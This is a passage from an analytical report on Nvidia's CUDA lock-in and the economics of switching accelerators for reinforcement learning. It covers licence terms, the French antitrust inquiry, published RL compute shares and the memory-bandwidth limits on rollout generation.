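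Most developers rely on libraries and rarely write kernels themselves. AMD has counterparts to many of Nvidia's libraries, but they can handle an unusual operation, number format or matrix size slowly or not at all. This is a more common problem than a library being missing altogether. A less popular library also has fewer users to find its bugs.

Large models also need software for communication between chips, which on Nvidia GPUs is usually a library called NCCL. Suppose eight chips train copies of a 32-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, each chip produces 64 gigabytes of gradients per step, and the chips have to add them together. In the standard ring method, each chip sends about 112 gigabytes to its neighbour. A replacement library that used the links at half the speed would double the transfer time. Some faults appear only when hundreds of chips run together, which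 makes them expensive to find.

Nvidia supplies debuggers, which help developers locate errors, and profilers, which show how much time each kernel takes. If another platform has worse tools, moving code to it takes more work, and so does fixing every later bug.

Finally, engineers' experience can tie them to CUDA. Someone who has spent ten years on CUDA knows which errors are harmless and which settings matter, and much of that knowledge doesn't carry over to other chips. An employer can retrain its staff or hire specialists, but specialists in less common platforms are harder to find. Koska (2026), in *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia's CUDA Moat*, blames CUDA itself for wasting engineers' time, and says he watched research teams spend 80% of their engineering hours managing GPUs. Koska is a start-up founder and gives no data for this figure. Teams that left CUDA would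 still have to manage their chips.

### What Nvidia's licence forbids

A translation layer can avoid most of this work by converting a compiled CUDA program so that it runs on another company's chip. The best-known example is ZLUDA, an open-source project. Nvidia restricts this approach in its licence, NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), which was last updated in January and came with CUDA 13.3 in May 2026. Users may not "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" anything they generate with the toolkit in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. Another section licenses the toolkit for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs".

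Nvidia can end a user's CUDA toolkit licence if the user breaks its terms and does not fix the breach within 30 days of a notice. It can end the licence immediately if the user violates Nvidia's intellectual property rights. It can also end the licence of anyone who joins legal proceedings against it over the toolkit.

Nvidia's rule against using translation layers for CUDA software has appeared online since 2021, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that Nvidia later added the same wording to the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6 and newer versions. The article suggests that the targets were ZLUDA, a project that Intel and AMD had both taken part in, and Chinese GPU makers that wanted to run CUDA code.

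As worded, the translation clause covers the output of Nvidia's tools, such as compiled code. It doesn't mention rewriting a program's source code for another chip, and Nvidia leaves developers the rights to their own applications. The clause therefore matters most to companies that have a program only in compiled form. Much of the software for RL, including vLLM, SGLang and verl, is open source, so anyone who wants to port it can start from the source. The licence forbids decompiling Nvidia's closed libraries for any purpose, so developers need independent replacements for them. For most RL developers, the licence is probably a smaller obstacle than the engineering work.

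### The French competition authority's assessment

The most detailed official view of CUDA's role comes from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, which opened an inquiry into generative AI in February 2024. It collected written contributions and heard from Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and others, then published its findings that June in *Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector* (2024).

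The authority found that Nvidia appeared to have a dominant position in the components needed to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI companies build their products on. But it thought it was too early to draw definite conclusions about how to define the relevant markets or how much power particular companies had in them. One respondent said that the main deep learning libraries almost always relied on CUDA and that few people seemed to use AMD's ROCm. The respondent expected the size and maturity of these ecosystems to produce inertia.

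The authority also reported a concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that have become essential. That compatibility is expected, since Nvidia makes both CUDA and the GPUs. It doesn't show how strong the lock-in is, which depends on how much a customer would lose by choosing another GPU with other software.

A dominant position isn't illegal in itself, so the authority would have to show that Nvidia abused it. French investigators had already raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, during a wider inquiry into cloud computing. After the opinion came out, the authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed an investigation of Nvidia itself, which could lead to a fine (heise, *AI: French antitrust authority opens investigation against Nvidia*). In July 2026, the official in charge of investigations told reporters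 that this one was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On 4 December, the authority and the French economy ministry hosted a meeting of G7 competition officials in Paris, as announced in Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

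The 2024 opinion was also written before RL used much compute. The Autorité de la concurrence wrote that fine-tuning needed far less computing power than initial training because it used much less data. One respondent thought a single GPU might be enough for inference. The opinion's evidence for CUDA's importance therefore comes mostly from pretraining and may not apply to RL.

### When switching pays

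A simple model shows how these costs affect a decision to switch. Suppose a company spends *V* a year on Nvidia chips. A rival offers chips with the same capacity on paper at a price that is lower by a fraction *s*, but its less mature software wastes a fraction *e* of that capacity. To do the same work, the company has to buy 1/(1 − *e*) times as much capacity, so its yearly bill becomes

*V* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *e*)

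The company also pays a one-off cost *F* to port its software. If it plans to use the new chips for *T* years, switching pays when

*T* × *V* × [1 − (1 − *s*)/(1 − *e*)] > *F*

As an illustration, suppose a company that switches from Nvidia gets a 30% discount but loses 20% in efficiency. Its new bill is 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%, of the old one, so it saves 12.5% a year. Over three years, a company that spends $1 million a year saves $375,000, so it stays with Nvidia if porting costs $500,000. A company that spends $1 billion a year saves $375 million, so it switches even if its port costs a hundred times as much, or $50 million.

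The small company is locked in by the usual definition, because the rival would be cheaper if not for the cost of moving. Much depends on the efficiency loss, as the same calculation shows for other values of *e*:

| Efficiency loss | Yearly saving as a share of spending | Yearly spending needed to justify a $500,000 port |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0% | $0.56 million |
| 10% | 22.2% | $0.75 million |
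| 20% | 12.5% | $1.33 million |
| 25% | 6.7% | $2.5 million |
| 30% | 0% | never pays |
| 40% | −16.7% | never pays |

If a rival chip's software wastes as much money as the chip's discount saves, even the largest company gains nothing by switching from Nvidia.

The formula also gives the smallest discount that would persuade a customer to leave:

*s* = 1 − (1 − *e*) × (1 − *F*/(*T* × *V*))

With an efficiency loss of 20% and a $500,000 port, the $1 million customer needs a discount of more than 33%, while the $1 billion customer needs just over 20%. Porting costs therefore mainly help Nvidia keep small customers, while rivals' inefficient software helps it keep customers of any size. A rival that wants the largest buyers should work on efficiency first, and to win small ones it also has to make porting nearly free.

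Rivals can pay part of the porting cost. The Autorité de la concurrence found that in 2024 Amazon offered start-ups up to $300,000 in additional cloud credits if they used its own AI chips. If the $1 million company in the example would have spent that money on computing anyway, the credits would cut its effective porting cost from $500,000 to $200,000, and its $375,000 saving would be enough to justify moving. But the authority warned that cloud credits can tie start-ups to a cloud provider, so the company might stop depending on CUDA but become dependent on Amazon.

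Nvidia can also respond by cutting prices. Koska puts its gross margin on hardware at 70%, which leaves room for it to match a 30% discount for an important customer. A large buyer that is able to leave CUDA might therefore get a lower price from Nvidia even if it never leaves.

### Nvidia's advantages besides software

Nvidia's market share alone can't show how much CUDA matters, because several other advantages also contribute to that share. If every AI program ran equally well on every accelerator, lock-in to CUDA would end, but Nvidia would probably still have many customers.

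If an Nvidia GPU does more work per dollar or per watt, buyers have reason to choose it even when they can move their software for free. In the switching model, this advantage shrinks the rival's discount for the same capacity, whereas poor software on the rival's chip increases the efficiency loss. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a benchmark measures a chip and its software together. A slow result on an AMD GPU may come from the chip or the software.

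A chip shortage can help or hurt Nvidia. The French authority heard in 2024 that buyers were struggling to get GPUs and that the biggest technology companies could negotiate better access. A company that can get a large allocation from Nvidia may take it whatever the software costs, while one that can't get enough may accept less familiar chips.

Nvidia also makes the high-speed links and switches that connect its GPUs. These matter most in large training runs, where chips constantly exchange data. Developers use the links through Nvidia's NCCL library, so part of the company's networking advantage comes from software.

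Cloud companies that depend on Nvidia for finance may keep buying its GPUs even if their customers' software would run on other chips. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) describes how Nvidia's financing schemes help smaller AI cloud companies buy its chips, and warns that these schemes could lead to an antitrust case. The French authority had raised the same subject in 2024 because of Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave, one of these companies.

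Nvidia may also gain influence over how developers find models. In September 2026, it agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, for almost $13 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* reports that US officials have asked how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors. If Nvidia later made models on the site easier to run on its own chips, its control of distribution could strengthen lock-in to its software.

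### The case that RL loosens lock-in

Generating rollouts is inference, so it does not need the kernels that compute gradients or the software that stores and updates optimiser state. A company can therefore port rollout generation to other chips without porting all the software that training requires.

The serving engine also hides the chip from the rest of the system. An RL framework sends vLLM or SGLang a prompt and gets back tokens and their probabilities, so its code doesn't have to account for which kernels produced them. If the chip's maker or volunteers adapt the engine to a new accelerator, that can reduce the porting work for every developer who uses the engine, and small companies gain the most. Google's TorchTPU and Amazon's TorchNeuron are meant to do something similar for PyTorch programs.

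Because generation takes up so much of an RL run, a developer that moves only that part to cheaper chips may save a lot while keeping its trainer on Nvidia GPUs.

Better compilers would make both parts easier to move. Koska argues that CUDA is losing its hold because of tools such as Triton, a language from OpenAI for writing GPU kernels in Python. The programmer describes operations on blocks of data, and the compiler handles the details for a particular chip. Another tool, MLIR, helps engineers build such compilers. Koska believes these tools nearly match the speed of CUDA code on several kinds of hardware.

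He gives little evidence for this. His main figure, that version 7 of AMD's ROCm software made inference up to 3.5 times as fast as earlier versions did, doesn't show how much of the gap with Nvidia remains. Even if a compiler lets a kernel run on a new chip without changes, an engineer may still have to tune it to run fast. In the switching model, such a tool lowers the porting cost, but the efficiency loss may stay high.

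Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training further into inference. This is some evidence against the broader claim that inference frees customers from Nvidia. It doesn't prove that developers are locked in, because Nvidia may be winning inference customers with chips that are better or easier to get. But companies won't necessarily leave Nvidia even when they can move their workloads.

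### The case that RL tightens lock-in

Generating rollouts is also harder than ordinary serving in some ways. A company that serves a finished model can load its weights once and use them for months, but an RL generator has to load new weights after every update, sometimes in the middle of a rollout. It also has to return accurate probabilities for the tokens it generates. Software ported to a non-CUDA chip may work well for a chatbot but lack these functions or perform them slowly.

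Moving only the generator to another company's chips can also worsen the training–inference mismatch, which Khatri and colleagues had to reduce to get their best results. Kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums because of rounding, and engines on two companies' chips use different kernels and often different compilers. But staying with CUDA doesn't remove the mismatch, because it occurs on Nvidia hardware too.

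These problems are hard to diagnose. If the reward stays flat during an RL run, the cause may be the task, the grader, the training method, the transfer of weights or a faulty kernel. Verma's search agent failed to learn because its queries were malformed. On an unfamiliar chip, Verma might have spent days checking the chip's software before finding that mistake. A well-tested platform doesn't prevent such failures, but it leaves developers with fewer possible causes to check.

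RL methods also change fast. Developers try new loss functions, new ways to handle old rollouts and new kinds of model, and each may require changes to both engines. Researchers who use Nvidia GPUs tend to release code that works there first. A company on another chip then has to keep porting new improvements itself or wait for someone else to port them.

The switching model can include this by subtracting a yearly maintenance cost *M*:

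*T* × {*V* × [1 − (1 − *s*)/(1 − *e*)] − *M*} > *F*

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a company spends $3 million a year on accelerators for RL, $2 million of it on generation, and considers moving only generation to a rival's chips. Those chips are 30% cheaper, and generation loses only 10% of their capacity because it needs simpler software. The company would save about $444,000 a year, or $1.33 million over three years. If the port costs $200,000 and the engine's developers handle all later maintenance, the company should switch.

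Now suppose the company needs to spend $400,000 a year to port new features and keep the two engines in agreement. Over three years, this maintenance takes $1.2 million of the saving. The remaining $133,000 doesn't cover the cost of the port, so the company should stay with Nvidia.

A company a hundred times as large would save about $44 million a year on its generator. Even if its maintenance cost ten times as much, or $4 million a year, it would have good reason to switch. Fast-changing RL code can therefore keep small developers on CUDA while the largest ones leave, unless the software on the rival's chip is inefficient enough to cancel the discount.

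## How much compute reinforcement learning takes today

A developer's savings from moving rollout generation to cheaper chips depend on how much compute RL uses. Published figures for RL, or for post-training as a whole, range from under 1% of a model's training compute to about 85%. Much of this spread comes from how developers count. Some count arithmetic operations, while others count chip hours or dollars, and many leave out failed runs or a base model that another company trained.

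### From R1-Zero to Composer

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the usual starting point. Its reinforcement learning (RL) took about 100,000 chip hours on Nvidia's H800s, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the roughly 2.66 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining the base model, V3. RL makes less use of a chip's arithmetic units than pretraining does, so it probably took less than 3.75% as many operations.

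A year later, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported a far higher share. It launched its coding model Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, according to the launch message in TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Digital Applied, a digital marketing firm, writes that Cursor used the same pretrained model as for Composer 1 but scaled up RL 20-fold, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least about 5% of the pretraining compute, not far from R1-Zero's share.

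The share kept rising. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). Composer 2.5 starts from the same base, and Cursor says on its *Composer* page that its own "additional training and RL" made up 85% of the total. Cursor's training used about 3 times as much compute as the base for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. If Cursor counted the same way both times, its own training compute nearly doubled between the two models.

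These figures are upper limits for RL because they include the continued pretraining that *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes as a stage before RL. Cursor doesn't publish the split between the two or say whether its percentages count operations or chip hours. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. RL and other later training would also have to grow tenfold to keep an 85% share, so their share could easily fall while the amount of RL rises.

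In smaller projects that adapt an existing model, RL's share of compute depends heavily on how much other training the project does. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU hours for its main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined, so RL took about 84% of the hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU hours of RL out of roughly 53,000, or 1.4%. The Indian project's RL run took almost half as many hours as the Cantonese one, but the project also used 17,000 hours for supervised fine-tuning and did continued pretraining on 974 billion tokens in one stage alone. Neither total includes the original pretraining of the base model.

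### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 run

Xiaomi has published one of the most detailed accounts of a large RL run. It streamed the training of two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on a public web page in September 2026 (TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026)). Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), puts the cost of RL at $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

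Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts. That is 49 times the batch size of 512 that Chen and colleagues used. About two-thirds of the tasks involved coding, and the rest included general tool use, visual design and cybersecurity. Rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so the trainer processed 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step.

During RL, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. The released version of Pro scored 71.9, after a later round of distillation that added other skills. The previous generation, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0, so most of the improvement between generations came before this RL run, in stages that included training on recorded examples of agents at work.

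Xiaomi divides Pro's RL cost into 43.8% for rollouts (about $1.14 million), 43.5% for training (about $1.13 million) and 12.7% for grading (about $0.33 million). Grading is expensive because another model does much of it. For most coding tasks, this model compares all the attempts at a problem, reads the code, runs extra tests if needed, and ranks the solutions that passed.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which 32 GPUs ran judge models alongside 208 other GPUs in the first RL stage and 224 in the second. The judge models ran on about 13% of the GPUs, close to their share of Xiaomi's costs. Grading with simple rules takes almost no time, and in the first RL stage of CantoneseLLM v2 it took 0.003 hours over 150 steps.

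### Counting the operations

A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Active parameters are the ones that a mixture-of-experts model uses for a given token. Training takes about six, because the backward pass needs twice as many operations as the forward pass. An RL token takes about eight, two in the generator and six in the trainer. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same figures to compare training methods.

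MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active parameters, and Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. Taking 3 billion tokens as a typical RL step:

- Pretraining: 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations
- One RL step: 8 × 42 billion × 3 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹ operations

An RL step processes one ten-thousandth as many tokens as pretraining, but each token takes a third more operations. RL would therefore need about 7,500 steps to match pretraining's compute.

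Xiaomi's run was far shorter. The report doesn't give the total number of steps, but its timeline of interruptions covers 30, and the spending suggests a similar number. At step 12, training Pro had used 25.1 billion tokens and cost $806,349, according to 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news article on the livestream. At that average of about $67,000 a step, $2.6 million would pay for 39 steps. At the same cost per token, it would pay for about 27 steps of 3 billion tokens each. If the run had 30 steps, RL took about 0.4% as many operations as pretraining.

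This count leaves out several kinds of work, starting with attention over long contexts. Ten of Pro's layers compare each token with every earlier one, which takes about 820,000 operations per earlier token, based on the model's published dimensions. In a 130,000-token rollout, a token has 65,000 others before it on average, so attention adds about 53 billion operations per token to the 84 billion of the ordinary forward pass. Pretraining also includes this work, but its early part used contexts of 32,000 tokens, where attention adds only about 13 billion. Including attention could therefore bring the 7,500 steps down to about 5,300. The reduction would be smaller if rollouts consisted of several shorter conversations, as some of Xiaomi's did, or if much of pretraining used the later 256,000-token contexts.

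The count also excludes rollouts that never reach the trainer. Xiaomi drops groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If it dropped half of all rollouts, generation would take four operations per parameter for each token kept, instead of two. The total would rise from eight to ten, and RL would match pretraining compute after 6,000 steps.

Generation also involves some repeated work. When the weights change in the middle of a rollout, the generator has to reprocess the text so far to rebuild its KV cache. Xiaomi also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them, so some of the main model's operations go to tokens it rejects. The grader adds more operations, for which Xiaomi reports only the cost in dollars.

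Even if accounting for these omissions doubled the work per token, matching pretraining would still take 3,750 steps, more than a hundred times as many as Xiaomi seems to have run. Microsoft AI (2026), by contrast, designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to keep improving it "over many thousands of steps". But the compute a run uses also depends on its batch size. Khatri and colleagues used 768 rollouts per step in most of their experiments, so one of Xiaomi's steps has as many rollouts as more than 30 of theirs.

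### Operations, chip hours and dollars

RL looks much larger when measured in dollars. Xiaomi hasn't published what Pro's pretraining cost, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that gives a rough estimate:

cost = operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into useful work. For pretraining on H800s, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip hour. At the middle values of 25% and $2.25, Pro's pretraining would have taken about 8.5 million chip hours and cost $19 million.

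| Measure | Pretraining | RL run of 30 steps | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens trained on | 30 trillion | 90 billion | 0.3% |
| Operations, by the simple count | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²² | 0.4% |
| Dollars | about $19 million (estimated) | $2.6 million | about 14% |

At about $87,000 a step, RL would match the estimated cost of pretraining after roughly 220 steps, but it would take 7,500 steps to match pretraining in number of operations. The dollar comparison is uncertain because the extremes of Denain and Wu's ranges put the cost of pretraining between $9 million and $42 million. At those extremes, RL would have cost between 6% and 29% as much as pretraining.

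The pretraining estimate may also be too low. Xiaomi's trainer does much the same computing as pretraining, yet by these figures it cost about 20 times as much per token. Longer contexts explain a small part of that difference. Restarts and waiting may explain more, as both runs stopped several times because of memory errors, network faults or crashes. But Xiaomi doesn't name its chips or their price. If it paid more than $3 an hour, pretraining probably also cost more than $19 million, which would make RL's share smaller.

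The split within Xiaomi's RL budget doesn't depend on this estimate, and it also shows that cost isn't proportional to operations. By the simple count, the trainer does three times as many operations as the generator, but the two cost almost the same, so each generator operation cost about three times as much as a trainer operation. This is partly because generation leaves arithmetic units idle. Discarded rollouts explain some of the rest, because the simple count leaves them out and the budget presumably includes them.

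In *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU hours, or 1.6%, but only 0.6% of the operations, because its utilisation stayed below 10%. R1-Zero's 3.75% also shrinks when converted from GPU hours to operations. If its RL ran at 10% utilisation and its pretraining at 25%, RL took 1.5% as many operations as pretraining. At 3% RL utilisation, the figure would be 0.45%. Both RL utilisation rates are plausible, since Denain and Wu use 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

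Developers who calculate operations from hardware records face the same uncertainty. Thomson's developers followed European Union guidelines, which multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak rate and the utilisation. They estimated utilisation from runs with small models and got 35% (±16.5 points) for the first RL stage, 56% (±19.3) for the second and 85% (±1.2) for continued pretraining. All three figures are far above those of EngGPT2 and of Denain and Wu, which suggests that Thomson's figures measure how often a chip is busy rather than how much useful arithmetic it does. If so, using them overstates the number of operations.

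A count of operations also doesn't measure chip time, because some operations take longer than others. Xiaomi's generator stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, which a chip can read and often multiply faster than 16-bit ones.

Chip hours are therefore the better guide to demand for accelerators, because a developer has to buy or rent a chip even while its arithmetic units are idle. But an old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, and comparing dollars partly corrects for that. RL spending has grown a lot since R1-Zero. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, R1-Zero's 100,000 chip hours cost $150,000 to $300,000, so Xiaomi spent roughly 9 to 17 times as much on Pro.

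### Compute outside the final run

The cost of a released model's final training run leaves out most of the computing behind it. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with what three companies spent on research and development (R&D) compute:

| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
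| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated training costs of the models each company released over a year that began one quarter after the start of the spending period, since companies pay for computing some months before a release. The rest of the money went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

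These shares don't isolate RL, because final runs include pretraining as well as post-training, and the other spending includes RL experiments. OpenAI's 9.6% does mean that RL in the final runs of its released models took at most about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. That limit doesn't cover RL elsewhere in the company, and the figure predates most of the growth in RL.

The estimates for the two Chinese companies are also uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes work on them. Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies, not hardware it owns. Final runs probably had a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips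 less efficiently.

Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final runs, and RL projects also need a lot of compute outside the final run. Xiaomi reports a second RL run of Pro, at least 20 steps long, to test whether to keep training the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts. The company also compared grading methods on Flash in runs of about 50 smaller steps. Before training, a coding agent attempted each candidate programming task four times so that another agent could check the tests. Xiaomi doesn't say whether the $2.6 million covers any of this.

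Failed runs and experiments also add to the total. CantoneseLLM v2's developers used 775 GPU hours on failed RL attempts, which added 46% to the compute used by the successful runs. The figures for the Indian model leave out discarded runs, retries and tests. The scaling study by Khatri and colleagues used more than four times as many GPU hours as R1-Zero's RL, and on newer chips. Experiments need chips just as final runs do, so RL's share of chip demand could be well above its share of any released model's training.

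### What the leading laboratories don't publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many operations or chip hours RL takes for their current models, how those divide among generation, training and grading, or how much RL they do in experiments. Xiaomi's run is a weak guide to theirs, because a company with far more chips may run many more steps, and Cursor's percentages don't give absolute amounts of compute. Epoch AI calls the public data on how RL scales "thin".

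Outside estimates have improved, but they don't yet separate out RL. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. RL can count as research or training, and its generators do nearly the same work as inference. Denain and Wu found that stock-market filings were the best source on compute spending, and they hoped for more filings from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But the filings from MiniMax and Z.ai gave R&D compute spending as a total, so Denain and Wu had to estimate how much went into each model.

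## What a reinforcement learning run demands of its hardware

In Xiaomi's RL run, generating rollouts cost about as much as training on them, even though it took far fewer operations, partly because a chip that generates text spends most of its time reading from memory. An RL run also needs CPUs for its environments and a network to move weights, caches and gradients between chips. If any of these is too slow, the others have to wait, so a chip's peak arithmetic rate is a poor predictor of an RL run's speed.

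### Why memory bandwidth limits generation

Nvidia's H200 is a useful example because Chen and colleagues used it in three of their four RL test runs. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists 141 GB of memory, 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (Nvidia gives 3,958 trillion, but that assumes a pattern of zeros in the weights that lets the chip skip half the work.) The H200 can therefore do about 412 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

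Generation needs far fewer. Take a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with 32 billion parameters stored at one byte each. To produce one token for one rollout, the chip reads 32 GB of weights and does two operations per byte. That is about 0.5% of what its arithmetic units could do in the same time. If the chip works on *B* rollouts at once, it does 2*B* operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the limit when

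2*B* = 412, or *B* ≈ 206

Reading the weights takes 6.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.03. The chip therefore takes 6.7 milliseconds to add one token to each rollout, whether it is running one rollout or 206. It produces 150 tokens a second with one rollout and about 31,000 with 206. Above 206, each rollout slows down. Real software reaches only part of either peak rate, but the gap is too large for that to close it.

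*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of larger batches in a real RL run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 and cutting the number of problems per step from 512 to 128, so each step had eight times as many rollouts. Generation sped up from 36.5 to 72.4 rollouts a second on the same hardware. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the larger batches, which made better use of the arithmetic units, and to more reuse of cached prompts. The share of rollouts that were useful for training also rose, from 41% to 62%, so the number of useful rollouts per second tripled, from about 15 to 45.

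### How the KV cache lowers the limit

The figure of 206 leaves out the KV caches, which the chip also has to store and reread. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token, at one byte per number. These dimensions are typical for a model of this size. The cache then takes 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for a rollout of 10,000 tokens. The weights leave 109 GB free on an H200, which is enough for 83 such rollouts.

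| Tokens held per rollout | Cache per rollout | Rollouts that fit on one H200 | Most tokens per second, all rollouts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | 831 | 28,300 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 GB | 83 | 2,800 |
| 32,000 | 4.2 GB | 25 | 880 |
| 130,000 | 17 GB | 6 | 210 |

With 83 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the chip reads almost its entire memory for each round of new tokens. The read takes about 29 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 3.

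A larger memory would hold more rollouts, but each would add another cache to read. Reading a 10,000-token cache takes 0.27 milliseconds, several times as long as the arithmetic for the new token. In this example, the two take equally long at about 1,200 tokens. Beyond that length, adding more rollouts cannot keep the H200's arithmetic units fully busy, so bandwidth matters even more for long rollouts than the simple calculation suggests.

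Developers can reduce this problem by changing the model or the software. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, compares each token with all earlier ones in only ten of its layers, which keeps its cache small. Speculative decoding also helps. As Peake explains, the main model checks several proposed tokens in one pass, so it reads the weights and cache only once for all of them.

### Mixture-of-experts models

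Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. It saves much less memory traffic when many rollouts run together, because their tokens go to different experts. Each layer sends a token to 8 of 128 experts. If the experts were chosen at random, 50 tokens would together use about 96% of them.

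A generator with a large batch therefore has to read almost all 235 billion parameters but does arithmetic for only 22 billion per token. It needs about 2,200 rollouts at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, about 10.7 times (235/22) as many as a dense model. Chen and colleagues split each copy of Qwen3-235B across eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Based on the model's published dimensions and 16-bit caches, that leaves room for at most about 140 rollouts at their limit of 32,000 tokens.

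### Four test runs

Chen and colleagues trained models to fix software in four set-ups, and in each one the trainer had to wait for rollouts.

| Model and RL software | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Longest rollout, in tokens | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, Prime RL | 64 H200 | 192 H200 | 32,000 | 30% |
| GLM-5, Prime RL | 128 H200 | 128 H200 | 64,000 | 74% |
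| Qwen3-235B, verl | 32, later 48 GB300 | 24 GB300 | 128,000 | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B, slime | 32 H200 | 64 H200 | 32,000 | 60% |

In the Qwen3-235B run on Prime RL, the generator had 192 GPUs and the trainer had 64, but the generator was still slower. It produced 1.95 rollouts a second, while the trainer could process 2.75. A batch of 512 rollouts therefore took about 263 seconds to generate and 186 seconds to train on. If generation speed had risen in proportion to the number of GPUs, the generator would have needed about 270 GPUs to keep the trainer busy, or more than four for each trainer GPU.

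The trainer wasn't efficient either, with a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 10.5%. Chen and colleagues say they gave up some trainer efficiency to help the generator. They also kept some of the trainer's data in CPU memory to make room on the GPUs, which may have slowed it further. While it was working, each trainer GPU still did about 13 times as much useful arithmetic per second as each generator GPU. This estimate counts six operations per parameter for training and two for generation, and leaves out rollouts that never reached the trainer.

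The team discarded 60% of the rollouts it started. It had also chosen tasks that were slightly too hard. After the first update, the number of problems with no successful attempt rose sharply, and the attempts on those problems gave the model no training signal.

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the opposite problem. For an average of 55% of the problems, all of the model's attempts succeeded, so more than half of the groups of attempts carried no training signal and the software dropped them. The trainer could have processed rollouts four or five times as fast as it received them. Easy problems explain only part of this gap, because the trainer would still have been idle about 40% of the time if every group had been useful.

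During GLM-5's training, tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51, and the responses between them grew longer. A division of chips that works at the start of a run can therefore be wrong by the end, which favours hardware that a developer can reassign.

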